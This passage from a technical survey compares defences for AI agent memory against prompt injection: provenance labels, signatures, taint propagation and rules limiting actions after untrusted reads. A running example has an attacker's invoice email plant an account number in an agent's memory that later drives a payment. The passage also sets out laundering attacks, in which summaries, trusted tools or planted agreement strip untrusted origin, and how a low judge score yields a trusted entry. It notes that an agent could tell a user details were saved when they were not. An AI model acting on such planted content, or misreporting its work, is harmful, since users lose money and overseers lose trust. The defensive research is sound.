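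The channel doesn't always identify the author, since an authentic email tool can return a stranger's words. PPMF therefore gives a trusted tool's output the lowest trust level of anything the tool read. Louck trusts a tool's output only if the tool is on a list of authoritative sources and every input to the call was trusted. Ouyang and Hou call tool output semi-trusted, because its origin is certain but an attacker may have influenced its contents. But their record has no trust level for this class, so the builder has to decide which level to assign.

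The code that sets the labels also needs protection from the agent's tools. *AgentKernel* notes that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs in the same process as the agent it governs, and that Microsoft describes this as application-level governance. With this setup, a malicious tool might be able to change the labels directly. *AgentKernel* proposes a separate layer that the agent can't bypass.

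### Three records compared

MemLineage, PPMF and TMA-NM store different parts of the tag.

| Item | MemLineage | PPMF | TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | A named user, agent, tool or outside party | No separate field | Only as a type of origin, such as "user" or "agent" |
| Channel | Implied by the writer and trust level | Source field, set from the channel | Origin field, set from the channel |
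| Particular source | Hash of the original data | Source field | None |
| Parents | List of entries, each with a weight | History of transformations | None in the record |
| Session label | None, but a hash of the model's full context | None | None |
| Time | To the nanosecond | No separate field | Time of writing |
| Trust | Four levels | Six levels, and a flag for outside content | Three permitted uses: none, inform, act |
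| Other fields | Entry ID, one-time random number, signature | Risk labels | Scope |

No record stores the session label directly. MemLineage's hash of the context could help an investigator who still had a copy of that context, but a policy engine can't determine from a hash whether the context was untrusted.

MemLineage's parent list records an entry's origin in the most detail, but it can refer only to other memory entries. The program would have to store the email as a separate entry before Monday's note could list it as a parent. PPMF would mark the note as external. TMA-NM would give it the permitted use "none", meaning the note alone can't authorise an action.

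The systems also treat missing information differently. In PPMF, an entry without a source counts as unknown and can't authorise anything risky. In MemLineage, an entry with no recorded parent is trusted by default. Ouyang and Hou show that this default is exploitable. The attack succeeded when the agent saved a derived entry without declaring its untrusted parent and had retrieved nothing beforehand that the program could have recorded as a parent. A stricter setting stops the attack by blocking sensitive actions based on an entry without parents, but it also blocks an instruction that the user saved directly, unless the user confirms it again. The stricter setting seems the better default for payments, where an extra confirmation takes little effort.

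### What a signature proves

MemLineage protects memory entries with digital signatures. Each writer has a private key for signing entries and a public key for checking them. When the agent saves an entry, the program puts every field except the signature into a fixed format, so the same entry always produces the same bytes. It signs those bytes with the writer's private key and adds a hash of the entry's ID and signature to a log. When the agent retrieves the entry, the program checks the signature and the log, and drops the entry if either check fails. If someone changes a stored entry's label from "external" to "trusted", the signature check fails.

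The log is a Merkle tree, the structure that Certificate Transparency uses to keep a public record of website certificates. The program hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Altering any entry changes the root. To prove that one entry is in a log of 256, the program needs only eight other hashes, one for each level of the tree, because 2⁸ = 256. When the program deletes an entry, it adds a marker with the reason and keeps the original hash, so nobody can change the history without being detected.

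The checks are fast. In Ouyang and Hou's measurements, writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and verifying one took less than 0.1. But generating a log proof took 18 times as long with 256 entries as with 16, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of entries. They attribute the increase to the depth of the tree, but the depth only doubles, from four levels to eight. A large store would probably need a better implementation.

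Ouyang and Hou tested signatures against three families of attack:

| Attack family | How the entry reaches memory | Whose key signs it | No defence | Signatures and log only | Full MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like AgentPoison | The attacker plants it directly | An outsider's unregistered key | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Like MemoryGraft | A message, document or tool result that the agent accepts as a normal write | The agent's | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
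| Through derivation | The agent summarises untrusted content and saves the summary | The agent's | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the last two families, the signature is genuine because the agent did write the entry, but the attack depends on what the agent was reading at the time. Monday's note would pass the same check, because the agent's key would sign the attacker's account number along with everything else. Full MemLineage stops these attacks by using the entry's list of parents to trace it back to the outside source.

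Each result in the table comes from a scripted run without a live model, so it shows which check stops which attack but doesn't measure how often attacks work. A related experiment with live models tested whether a stored summary derived from an outside document would later prompt an email. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 runs and GPT-5.4 mini sent it in 2 of 10. Neither model sent it in any run with MemLineage. These samples are small, but they are consistent with the scripted results.

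Signatures are most useful against an attacker who can change the stored memory but can't use the keys. The malicious OpenClaw add-ons described earlier, which altered agents' memory files, are a plausible example. But an add-on that runs with the same permissions as the program holding the agent's key may be able to sign its changes. Ouyang and Hou exclude attackers who have taken over the host program.

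TMA-NM also keeps a log in which each record of a write or decision includes a hash of the previous record. When Louck removed the log, neither the attack success rate nor the share of completed tasks changed. The log helps people investigate an incident afterwards, and the enforcement comes from the labels.

### How much one label covers

A tag can cover a whole store, a file, an entry or a single claim. Suppose Wednesday's summary has a line about Acme, based on the attacker's email, and a line with Bolt's account number, which the user typed.

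| What one label covers | What Monday's email taints | What the program has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Everything in memory | One label |
| File | Every line in the same file as the summary | One label per file |
| Entry | The whole summary, including the line about Bolt | One tag per entry |
| Claim | The amount and account number for Acme | One tag per value, linked to its source |

Labeling each claim is the most precise option, but something has to divide the text into claims. If the model does the dividing, it can attach Bolt's trusted label to Acme's account number. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by focusing on values that a tool call can use, such as an account, a web address or a recipient, which ordinary code can match against the stored records. If several records match, the code keeps them all and applies the lowest trust level. In their tests, which included partial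 matches and unrelated confirmations, this method blocked all 50 attacks and allowed all 50 confirmed legitimate actions.

Ouyang and Hou compared a single label for the whole context with labels on individual values, in 13 tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material. The single label blocked all 13 tasks, while the individual labels allowed nine to go ahead and still kept the attacker's value out in every case. The tasks were scripted, so the exact ratio matters less than the reason for it. When each value has its own label, an untrusted note doesn't block a payment whose details came from a trusted bill.

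Exact matching fails when there is no value to match, as with the agent's own judgement that a supplier is reliable. Louck also concedes that an attacker could disguise a value to evade the text matching he used in one of his studies. A sensible design would tag every entry and add separate tags only for values within it that code can trace exactly. The entry's tag would apply to everything else in it.

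### Notes files

Plain notes files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md have no fields for source tags. Their lines may come from the user, the agent, a colleague or a template found online, and anyone with a text editor can move or merge them. A tag added as a comment would be ordinary text, so the model could copy, change or invent one.

One option is a sidecar record, a separate file or database that only the program can change. It stores a hash and a tag for each line. When the agent loads the notes, the program hashes each line and looks up its tag, treating any line without a match as untrusted. A line keeps its tag when it is moved, because its hash stays the same. Rewording changes the hash, so if a user corrected a spelling mistake in a trusted line outside the program, the program would treat that line as untrusted. If someone copies the notes to another computer without the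 sidecar, the copy loses all its tags, much as a file can lose its Mark of the Web.

Version control, which records who changed each line of a file, has the same weakness as a signature when used as a sidecar. It can show that the agent, or the developer whose account the agent was using, added the Acme line on Monday, but not that the account number came from an email.

Another option is to keep trusted and untrusted notes in separate files. A tainted session may write only to the untrusted file, and opening that file taints the session. This requires only one label per file and no matching of lines. However, if the user dictates a preference after the agent has read an email, that preference goes into the untrusted file. Consolidation must also keep the two files separate, because merging them into one summary would mix trusted and untrusted notes again.

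The strictest option makes the file read-only for the agent, so only a person can change it. Ouyang and Hou describe a related design, RTW-A, from work on agents that spread malicious instructions through shared files. RTW-A combines sealed configuration files with controls on what agents may promote into memory. Read-only files suit standing instructions that rarely change, but the agent then needs somewhere else to keep what it learns. They also don't protect against an accepted pull request or a template the developer copied without checking.

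For a coding agent, the most practical arrangement is probably a read-only instruction file and a separate store of tagged entries for everything the agent writes.

### What OpenAI documents for Codex

According to OpenAI's documentation page *Memories*, as it stood in May 2026, the company's coding agent, Codex, has a setting called `disable_on_external_context` that stops it from creating memories from conversations that used external context. The page's examples of external context are web search, tool search and calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. An older name for the setting referred only to MCP and web search.

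*Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide from the same month, shows the setting switched off in a sample configuration. According to the guide, memory itself is off by default. Once the user turns it on, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while (six hours in the sample) before creating memories from it. By then, Codex can check whether the agent searched the web at any point in the conversation.

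The setting is a simple version of the defence in which tainted sessions can't write to memory. It keeps the whole conversation out of memory, including anything the user said before the first search. Its protection depends on what Codex counts as external. For example, text that an outsider contributed to a code repository can reach the agent through an ordinary file read, which may not count as external.

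If the setting stays off, the origin of each memory matters more. Vaughan describes a layout in which Codex keeps a recap of each conversation, a folder for inputs from particular plugins or sources, and a separate summary file that goes into the system prompt. The recaps could serve as parents for the lines in that summary if each line keeps a link to its recap. In documentation from March 2026, OpenAI tells users to treat web results as untrusted, even when they come from its own cached index. By the same reasoning, a memory based on those results should start out labeled untrusted.

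### When the channel is wrong

All these designs assume that the program identifies the channel correctly. Louck states this as a formal assumption on which all his guarantees depend, and suggests supporting it with measures such as signed tool responses. Jiang and colleagues also assume that labels match their sources and that nobody can alter stored text.

Xu and colleagues measured what happens when the records contain errors, using the same 726 cases:

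| Error | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Source missing, 10% of the time | 0% | 89% |
| Source missing, 20% of the time | 0% | 81% |
| Source changed to user history, 10% of the time | 0% | 100% |
| Confirmation forged, 10% of the time | 9% | 100% |
| Action's risk understated, 10% of the time | 11% | 100% |

Missing records blocked some of the user's legitimate actions, because PPMF refuses when the source is unknown. Forged confirmations and understated risks let attacks through about as often as the errors occurred, so nothing else in the system caught them. Recording outside content as the user's history caused no harm here, but only because the risky actions required a confirmation, which history alone can't provide.

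An attacker can also take control of a trusted tool and send false values through a genuine channel. Louck's requirement of two independent trusted sources limits the damage. In his tests on three models, no attack succeeded with one compromised source, but 67 percent succeeded with two independent ones. When the two compromised sources belonged to the same organisation, 67 percent of attacks also succeeded if the sources were counted separately, but none did if they were counted as one.

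The benchmarks usually supply the correct labels, so they are a poor measure of how often a real system would get the labels wrong. In Ouyang and Hou's AgentDojo tests, for instance, the benchmark's own answers stood in for authenticated sources, such as invoices from a bank's software. A real assistant would have to recognise those sources itself when the data arrived.

Even without an attack, other people's content can reach the agent through the user's own channel. A user may paste a web page into the chat, or forward a stranger's email from their own address. OpenAI's *Chronicle* documentation, as of May 2026, describes a harder case, a Codex feature that generates memories from what is on the user's screen. The screen may show the user's own document next to a stranger's email, and both reach the agent through the same channel. Unless the program can separate them, it is safest to label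 everything it captures as untrusted, including what the user wrote.

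## How rewriting strips an entry of its origin

A correct label on Monday's email protects Friday's payment only if a program copies the label to each memory entry that the agent derives from the email.

### Three kinds of laundering

Louck describes three ways untrusted content can wrongly come to be trusted. The agent can summarise it, a trusted tool can repeat it, or several planted sources can seem to agree on it.

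In the invoice example, the rewriting is the agent's own summary. On Wednesday the program loads Monday's note, which has the attacker's account number in its text and "untrusted" in its tag. The model receives the text and writes a line with the amount and the account number. It leaves out that the details came from an email, because a summary has to be short. The program saves the line as a new entry. If the program labels entries by who wrote them, it now records the agent as the author. If it labels them by their wording, it finds an ordinary statement about a supplier. Monday's note still has the right label, but the agent may never load that note again.

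For the second kind, suppose the agent also enters the invoice in the company's accounting system on Monday. When the agent looks up Acme there a month later, the system returns the attacker's account number through an authenticated channel. The system is working correctly, and nobody has broken into it.

The attacker fakes agreement by sending the same account number from three email addresses and posting it on a web page. An agent that merges duplicate notes might then write that several sources confirm the number. The attacker wrote all four messages, so together they are no better evidence than the first email.

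Louck calls a defence malleable if such changes can raise an entry's trust. Write D(x) for the trust level that the defence gives to entry x, and t for any sequence of these changes. The defence is malleable if

D(t(x)) > D(x) for some x and some t.

### What models do to sources when they summarise

Xu and colleagues tested how often a model writes a memory that hides an outside source. In each scenario, a model read outside content and wrote a memory. In a later task, an agent retrieved the memory and could take a high-risk action. The laundering rate is the share of memories that presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. In one example, a web page recommends a numbered workflow for setting up monitors, and the memory describes it as the user's own.

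The results below are for a prompt that asked for helpful memories and didn't mention sources.

| Model that wrote the memories | AgentDojo: laundered | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | Synthetic: laundered | Synthetic: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95.8% | 5.2% | 86.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.0% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 10.4% | 100% | 56.7% |
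| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 49.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 5.2% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

In the AgentDojo scenarios, almost every memory hid its source, even with models for which few attacks worked. Xu and colleagues conclude that a low attack success rate doesn't make a memory safe, because the false history stays in the store and could support a later action. That seems right, but the low rates are also hard to interpret. With memories from Qwen2.5-14B and no defence, the agent carried out only 1 of the 24 legitimate actions in these scenarios, so this set-up is a poor test of whether a laundered memory is harmless.

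Among the Qwen models, attack success on AgentDojo rose with model size, while the laundering rate hardly changed. This fits the suspicion that better summaries keep more of what an attack needs, but the pattern comes from only four models in one family, and the synthetic results rise less steadily.

Asking the model to mention sources in the memory did not help on its own. With Qwen2.5-3B, attack success rose from 86.7 percent without such a prompt to 96.7 percent with it on the synthetic scenarios, and from 8.3 to 21.9 percent on AgentDojo. A filter that searched the finished summaries for signs of an outside source stopped no attacks, because the summaries no longer contained those signs.

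The tests used small models from 2023 and 2024, with only 30 malicious synthetic cases and 96 based on AgentDojo. A current model would probably be more reliable at following an instruction to keep sources. But a more capable model could still omit them, because a summary has to leave something out and "according to an email" looks like a detail that can be cut.

### Rules for labelling a derived entry

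A coarse rule, used in the formal model of FIDES and the email assistant of Piet and colleagues, gives a new entry the worst label of anything in the model's context. Rewriting can't remove the taint because the label doesn't depend on the summary's wording, but one tainted note taints the whole summary.

Ouyang and Hou try to be more selective in MemLineage. In an entry's lineage, its chain of links to earlier entries, each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, with 1 for entries derived from trusted material and 2 for entries derived from untrusted material. With θ as the threshold, the new entry's level is

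trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > θ }.

The entry takes the worst level among the parents that influenced it strongly enough, and the program ignores the rest.

The result then depends on the weights, which MemLineage can set in three ways. A coarse setting gives weight 1 to every memory entry the agent had retrieved. A second option uses another language model as a judge to score how much each parent entry influenced the new text. A third adds up the attention the writing model paid to each parent entry, which requires access to the model's internals. Ouyang and Hou left tests of the attention method to later work.

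MemLineage's coarse setting is a little narrower than the rule for the whole context. According to the description of the software, it builds the automatic list of parents from the most recent retrieval. Suppose the agent loads the Acme note on Wednesday, loads the Bolt note separately, and then writes the summary. MemLineage would apparently record only the Bolt note as a parent, although the model has read both.

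The judge receives at most 20 candidate parents and only the first 2,000 characters of each, so it would miss an account number at the end of a long invoice. If the program can't reach the judge, it assigns a low weight, which Ouyang and Hou describe as the safe response. But under their rule, a low weight removes the taint unless the threshold is even lower, so a high weight seems safer.

PPMF, the system of Xu and colleagues, labels each claim in an entry with one of six authority levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A claim can have no more authority than the weakest observation that supports it. To find a claim's support, the program first follows recorded pointers to memory entries, then falls back on matching exact values. If the match is partial or missing, it treats every retrieved memory as support, so a single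 external memory among them limits the claim to the external level.

Another source for a claim can therefore lower its authority. If the user told the agent Bolt's web address and a stranger's email repeats it, a summary based on both has only the authority of the email, unless the system has recorded a confirmation. This is safe, but it would let an outsider hinder legitimate work by repeating true facts.

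In Louck's system, TMA-NM, an entry's authority depends on its origin, so anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted, however harmless it looks. The agent can use a note it wrote from other material as information, but not as authorisation for an action.

The rules give Wednesday's summary different labels if it has one line about Acme, based on the email, and one with Bolt's account number, which the user typed.

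| Rule | Acme line | Bolt line |
|---|---|---|
| Worst label in the context | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| MemLineage with a judge | Untrusted if the Acme note scores above the threshold, otherwise trusted | Same as the Acme line, since the entry has one label |
| PPMF | External | The user's |
| TMA-NM | Untrusted | Untrusted, if both lines are in one entry |

TMA-NM handles trusted tools that repeat untrusted content by applying its rule about tool inputs when the agent calls the tool, because the program can't inspect the tool's internal workings. This works when the agent passes the attacker's account number to a currency converter and gets it back.

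It is less clear that TMA-NM works for the accounting system. On Monday the agent stores the number in that system. A month later it requests Acme's details using only the supplier's name, which the user typed. If the accounting system is on the list of authoritative tools, it seems TMA-NM would trust the answer. To prevent this, the tool would have to store and return a label with the record, or the builder would have to keep any tool the agent can write to off the list.

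### How a threshold loses the taint

Ouyang and Hou prove a persistence theorem for the weighted rule. If every link in a chain of entries p₀ → p₁ → … → pₖ has a weight above θ, and trust(p₀) is at least 2, then trust(pₖ) is at least 2. The proof goes one link at a time. A maximum can't be smaller than any of the values it covers, so each link passes on a level of at least 2.

The theorem says nothing about whether the weights are right. To explore this, Ouyang and Hou replaced the judge with a script whose confidence falls at each rewrite. The weight of the K-th link is

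w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1).

The rule compares each link's weight with the threshold separately and doesn't multiply the weights along the chain. The taint survives K rewrites only if the last link, which has the lowest weight, is above the threshold.

| Rewrite | Weight of the link | θ = 0.10 | θ = 0.20 | θ = 0.30 | θ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | 0.630 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
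| 3 | 0.441 | kept | kept | kept | lost |
| 4 | 0.309 | kept | kept | kept | lost |
| 5 | 0.216 | kept | kept | lost | lost |

A threshold of 0.30 preserves the taint through four rewrites but loses it at the fifth. Ouyang and Hou conclude that a system that allows five rewrites needs a threshold of 0.10 or less, though by their own formula any threshold below 0.216 would work. The 0.10 figure comes from the thresholds they tested, which jumped from 0.10 to 0.30. They didn't test 0.20 or a chain of four rewrites, but the table's entries for these follow from the formula.

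Suppose the program stores Monday's email as an entry. The agent then rewrites it five times in succession, first as the Acme note and then as weekly, monthly, quarterly and annual summaries. With a threshold of 0.30, the annual summary is labelled trusted, and so is anything the agent later derives from it alone. The account number is the same in every version, so its effect on a payment hasn't weakened.

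The label becomes fully trusted, not just a little less suspect, because of MemLineage's default. When no parent has a weight above the threshold, there are no parents to take the maximum over, and MemLineage returns "trusted". The paper first defends this as conservative, since the program doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but its discussion of limitations concedes that "trusted" is also the most permissive label for the policy engine. That permissiveness matters more for security, because an attacker who persuades the judge to score every parent low gets a trusted entry.

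Taint can also fall below the threshold without a long chain, when a new entry has one external parent and several trusted ones. In another scripted check with a threshold of 0.30, such an entry stayed tainted when the external parent's weight was 0.50 but lost the taint when it was 0.20. A weekly summary of ten emails could plausibly give the attacker's email a weight that low.

Setting the threshold to zero fixes this, because any positive weight then passes on the taint. But if the judge gives almost every parent a small positive score, the result is nearly the same as under the coarse rule, with an extra model call for each entry. A higher threshold is more precise but leaves some real influence unrecorded.

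No live model produced these weights. A real judge might stay confident through five rewrites or fail to identify the source by the second. Ouyang and Hou leave proving any minimum accuracy to future work.

### The case against lineage

Louck argues that defences based on content or lineage can't be secure against laundering, but defences that bind authority to origin can. He states this as three theorems about a model of an agent's memory. In the model, security means that no entry of untrusted origin authorises a consequential action unless enough independent trusted sources support it or the user authorises that exact action.

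- **T1:** if the rule decides from an entry's content, or from a derivation link that can be worked out from content, an attacker can reach a state that violates the condition.
- **T2:** if the system doesn't bind origin when it writes an entry, an attacker can also reach such a state.
- **T3:** if authority follows origin, and only independent trusted sources or the user can raise it, no reachable state violates the condition.

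A model checker, a program that goes through every state a model can reach, tested these claims. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two independent sources. For T3, the checker went through 3,270 states. The violation it found for T1 has three steps: the agent stores untrusted content, paraphrases it and acts on it. To extend T3 beyond these limits, Louck uses a condition that the checker confirmed every step preserves, and argues by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference. He notes that this isn't a fully machine-checked proof for memories of any size.

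As worded, T1 is slightly too strong, because a filter that blocks every action is also a rule about content, and no attacker gets past it. Louck's experiments support the weaker claim that a rule about content can't be both safe and useful. He had a model score laundered memories for malice and tried the full range of cut-offs on 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions. The only cut-off that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest cut-off that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9 percent of attacks succeeded.

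T3 has a more important limit. In the model, paraphrasing changes a stored item's content and links but not its origin. On Wednesday, however, the agent writes a new entry, and the program has to work out that the entry derives from Monday's email. T3 shows that the design is secure if the program does this correctly, but laundering happens at this step.

Louck also ran a benchmark on eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The figures for laundered attacks are averages over the three kinds of laundering.

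| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Labels within a session only | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

The effect of laundering is clearest in the content row, where the defence stopped every direct attack but no more laundered attacks than having no defence. TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts for each kind of laundering, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2 percent.

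In a separate test, Mem0 rewrote the stored content while TMA-NM kept the origin labels in its own record. The undefended agent carried out the attack in half of 96 runs, and the agent with TMA-NM never did. This is evidence that labels can survive a real memory system that merges and rewrites facts, though the test had only two attack scenarios.

One author, Louck, designed TMA-NM, built the benchmark and wrote the rules that stand in for competing systems, so the comparison needs independent replication. The lineage row measures Louck's rule for representing lineage systems, not MemLineage itself. This rule refuses an action if it finds a live link to an untrusted ancestor and allows the action if the history is unclear. The laundering attacks are built to break that link.

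MemLineage's coarse setting would be harder to defeat with a summary. It links a new entry to a parent because the program retrieved that parent, so rewording the entry can't remove the link. Nobody could infer such a link from the content, so T1, read literally, doesn't cover it. In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, the coarse setting kept the taint through one, two, three and five rewrites at every threshold below 1. Planted agreement doesn't defeat it either, since the worst level among several untrusted parents is still untrusted.

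Louck's lineage rule, his stand-in for MemLineage, can behave very differently from the original. In another of his studies, the rule let 78 percent of attacks modelled on Trojan Hippo succeed, the same as with no defence. He explains that the attacker's address didn't contradict anything in a trusted register. MemLineage doesn't look for such contradictions, and would refuse to send the message because the address came from an outside source, provided it had recorded the source.

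The criticism does hold where MemLineage relies on a judge's weights, and where the program never recorded a parent. In both cases, a gap in the record leaves the entry trusted by default, so the agent is allowed to act on it. TMA-NM handles the same gap better. If its program fails to link Wednesday's summary to the email behind it, the summary still counts as the agent's own note, which can't authorise a payment.

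A stricter default for lineage helps with only part of the problem. On three models, Louck compared his lineage rule with a version that refuses when the history is unclear:

| | Unclear history allowed | Unclear history refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks through the agent's summary | 78% | 0% |
| Attacks through a trusted tool | 74% | 74% |
| Attacks through planted agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate actions with unclear history | 100% | 0% |

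The tool attacks still work because the value is clearly linked to a source that the rule trusts. MemLineage may share this weakness, since a builder who treats its semi-trusted tool output as trusted would let the attacker's account number through.

Louck says that a lineage system with labels bound to origin would count as a case of his own design. By that definition, much of MemLineage's coarse setting already qualifies. The dispute is more about who decides that a link exists, and what happens when there isn't one, than about whether to record lineage.

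### Why narrower labels are unreliable

Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that the only safe assumption at present is that a language model's output carries the labels of all of its inputs. This leads to what they call label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

Their reasoning about prompt injection explains why this is hard to avoid. A model that acts on what it reads has to produce output that reflects it, even when the model refuses to follow any instruction in the text. To leave a source out of the label, the program would need a guarantee that the source couldn't have affected the output, whatever the attacker had written in it. No current system can offer that guarantee. A judge model's score falls short because it assesses only one text, and the judge has also read the attacker's words. Deleting a source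 and seeing no change in the output is better evidence, but only about that source, task and run. As a long-term possibility, Christodorescu and colleagues suggest building models whose internal workings can be inspected and restricted by a security policy.

NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues' auditing tool, is the most developed attempt at finer tracking. It tracks meaning as well as exact text, so it can link a reworded summary to its source web page, but it missed about one in fifteen real flows on their benchmark. Ouyang and Hou add that its labels have no cryptographic protection, so someone with access to the memory store could change them.

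A tool like this is much safer for adding taint than for removing it. If it detects that an answer from the accounting system matches a stranger's invoice, it can flag a connection that the coarse rule missed, and if the flag is wrong, the user only has to give one unnecessary confirmation. If it clears an entry by mistake, the agent pays the attacker.

A program can also get narrower labels by giving the model less to read at once. On Wednesday it could summarise the Acme note and the Bolt note in separate calls, each given only one note, and join the two lines with ordinary code. The coarse rule would then taint only the Acme line. But a model given one note at a time can't detect contradictions or duplication between notes, and finding these is one of the main reasons to rewrite memory.

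## What an agent may do after reading a tainted entry

The right label on Wednesday's summary can stop Friday's payment only if a program checks the label and decides what the agent may do. A strict check can also block work that the user wants done. The builder can intervene before untrusted content enters memory, when the agent reads an entry back, or when it requests a tool call. The builder can also have a model plan the work without seeing what the entries contain.

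### Keeping untrusted content out of memory

An agent can avoid most tainted entries by storing only the user's own words. Piet and colleagues tested this defence on three of their four kinds of memory. The program discarded the agent's replies and all tool results before saving anything. They left out the fourth kind, a notes list the model writes to by calling a tool. A planted instruction could make the model save the attacker's text there, and repeatedly telling the model to save only the user's words did not reliably prevent this.

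With this defence, memory keeps only Monday's request from the user to look up the Acme invoice and keep the details, not the agent's reply with the attacker's account number. To pay Acme on Friday, the agent has to search the mailbox again, and it will probably find the same email. The attack then takes place within a single session, where a rule about untrusted reads can require a confirmation. Without such a rule, the attacker still gets the money. The account number can also reach memory through the user, who might copy it from the agent's reply into a question.

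The write block described earlier is stricter because once the agent has opened the inbox, it saves nothing, not even a preference the user dictates. The notes list gives no error when a save is blocked, so on Monday the agent could tell the user it had kept the invoice details when it hadn't. Returning an error message would prevent this.

Piet and colleagues also tried cutting every entry to 80 characters. A planted instruction needs a trigger and an action, and a short limit may separate them or cut one off. The limit wouldn't help with the invoice, since a supplier's name, an amount and an account number fit in 80 characters.

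### Letting the entry taint the session

The last defence in Piet and colleagues' comparison lets the agent save and read anything but restricts what it does afterwards. It uses the two labelling rules described earlier, so opening the inbox or loading a tainted entry taints the rest of the session. From then on, the program blocks every call to the tools that send, reply to or forward email. The agent receives a fixed error message and can carry on with other work.

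They prove by contradiction that the delayed attack can't succeed. Suppose a planted entry causes the agent to send an email in a later session. That session must be clean, because the program sends email only from clean sessions. But the attacker's text can enter memory only after the agent has opened the inbox, so the entry is tainted, and loading it taints the later session, which contradicts the requirement that the session be clean. The proof doesn't depend on any assumption about the model, so it holds however the attacker words the email.

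The proof assumes that the builder has correctly listed the tools that bring in untrusted content and the tools that act on the outside world. On Friday, the policy stops the payment only if the payment tool is on the second list. A tool that opens web pages belongs on both lists, because a page can contain planted text and the requested address can carry private data out.

### What these defences cost

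Piet and colleagues measured how well the assistant did seven types of ordinary task under each defence, with no attack under way. They report two averages of the seven success rates, s₁ to s₇:

- arithmetic mean = (s₁ + … + s₇) / 7
- harmonic mean = 7 / (1/s₁ + … + 1/s₇), or 0 if any rate is 0

If every type of task is equally common, the arithmetic mean gives the share of all work that survives. The harmonic mean falls sharply when one type has a low success rate. If six types succeed every time and the seventh succeeds 25 percent of the time, the arithmetic mean is 89 percent and the harmonic mean is 70 percent.

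The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each cell shows attack success after 100 harmless sessions, then the arithmetic mean, then the harmonic mean, all in percent.

| Defence | Notes list | Extracted facts | Indexed conversation | Carried-over conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 74 / 72 | 80 / 94 / 93 | 85 / 99 / 99 | 100 / 86 / 0 |
| Store only the user's words | Not tested | 10 / 76 / 50 | 5 / 89 / 70 | 5 / 75 / 0 |
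| No writes after an untrusted read | 0 / 54 / 0 | 5 / 66 / 0 | 5 / 71 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 0 |
| Entries cut to 80 characters | 85 / 59 / 48 | 20 / 79 / 64 | 30 / 89 / 88 | Not tested |
| Session taint | 0 / 51 / 0 | 0 / 65 / 0 | 0 / 71 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 0 |

Session taint stopped every attack on every kind of memory, but its harmonic mean is 0 for all of them because it blocks tasks in which the agent reads mail and then sends mail. For carried-over conversations, the harmonic mean was already 0 without a defence, because the assistant couldn't recall details that came before about a million tokens of later text, so the 0 there isn't evidence about the defence.

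The 5 percent that remains with the write block is one test case in twenty. Gemini also leaked data in one case with no memory, so the agent may have found the attacker's email in the inbox again. On GPT-5-mini, session taint, the write block and storing only the user's words each cut attack success to zero wherever they applied.

The individual scores show more clearly what each defence breaks. These are for Gemini with indexed conversations:

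| Task | No defence | User's words only | No writes after an untrusted read | 80 characters | Session taint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall something the user said | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall it after a very long gap | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reuse the agent's own earlier answer | 95 | 25 | 95 | 85 | 95 |
| Recall something from a session that read mail | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
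| Answer an email with text the user supplies | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Answer an email using memory from a session that read mail | 95 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Answer an email using memory from clean sessions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |

The last score for session taint is hard to explain. Piet and colleagues expected the policy to block this task, which they describe as reading an email and replying to it, but the agent succeeded every time. Perhaps the agent never opened the inbox in these tests. If the policy blocked this task, the arithmetic mean would fall from 71 to 56 percent.

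How much a defence costs a user depends on which tasks they do most. With no public data on what people ask such assistants to do, Piet and colleagues invented three plausible mixes. Applying their weights to the scores above gives these shares of tasks completed:

| Mix of tasks | User's words only | No writes after an untrusted read | Session taint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly recall | 86.5% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
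| Balanced | 94.0% | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| Much email | 89.5% | 72.3% | 72.3% |

Even the email-heavy mix gives 30 percent of its weight to recall after a very long gap, which none of these three defences harmed. Someone who uses the assistant mainly to answer email would lose far more under session taint.

### Checking the arguments that matter

Session taint would stop Friday's payment if the agent had loaded a tainted note, even if the user had typed the account number from a signed contract. A more selective policy checks where the important arguments of a call came from, so it can let the agent read the tainted summary and still pay an account whose number came from a trusted source.

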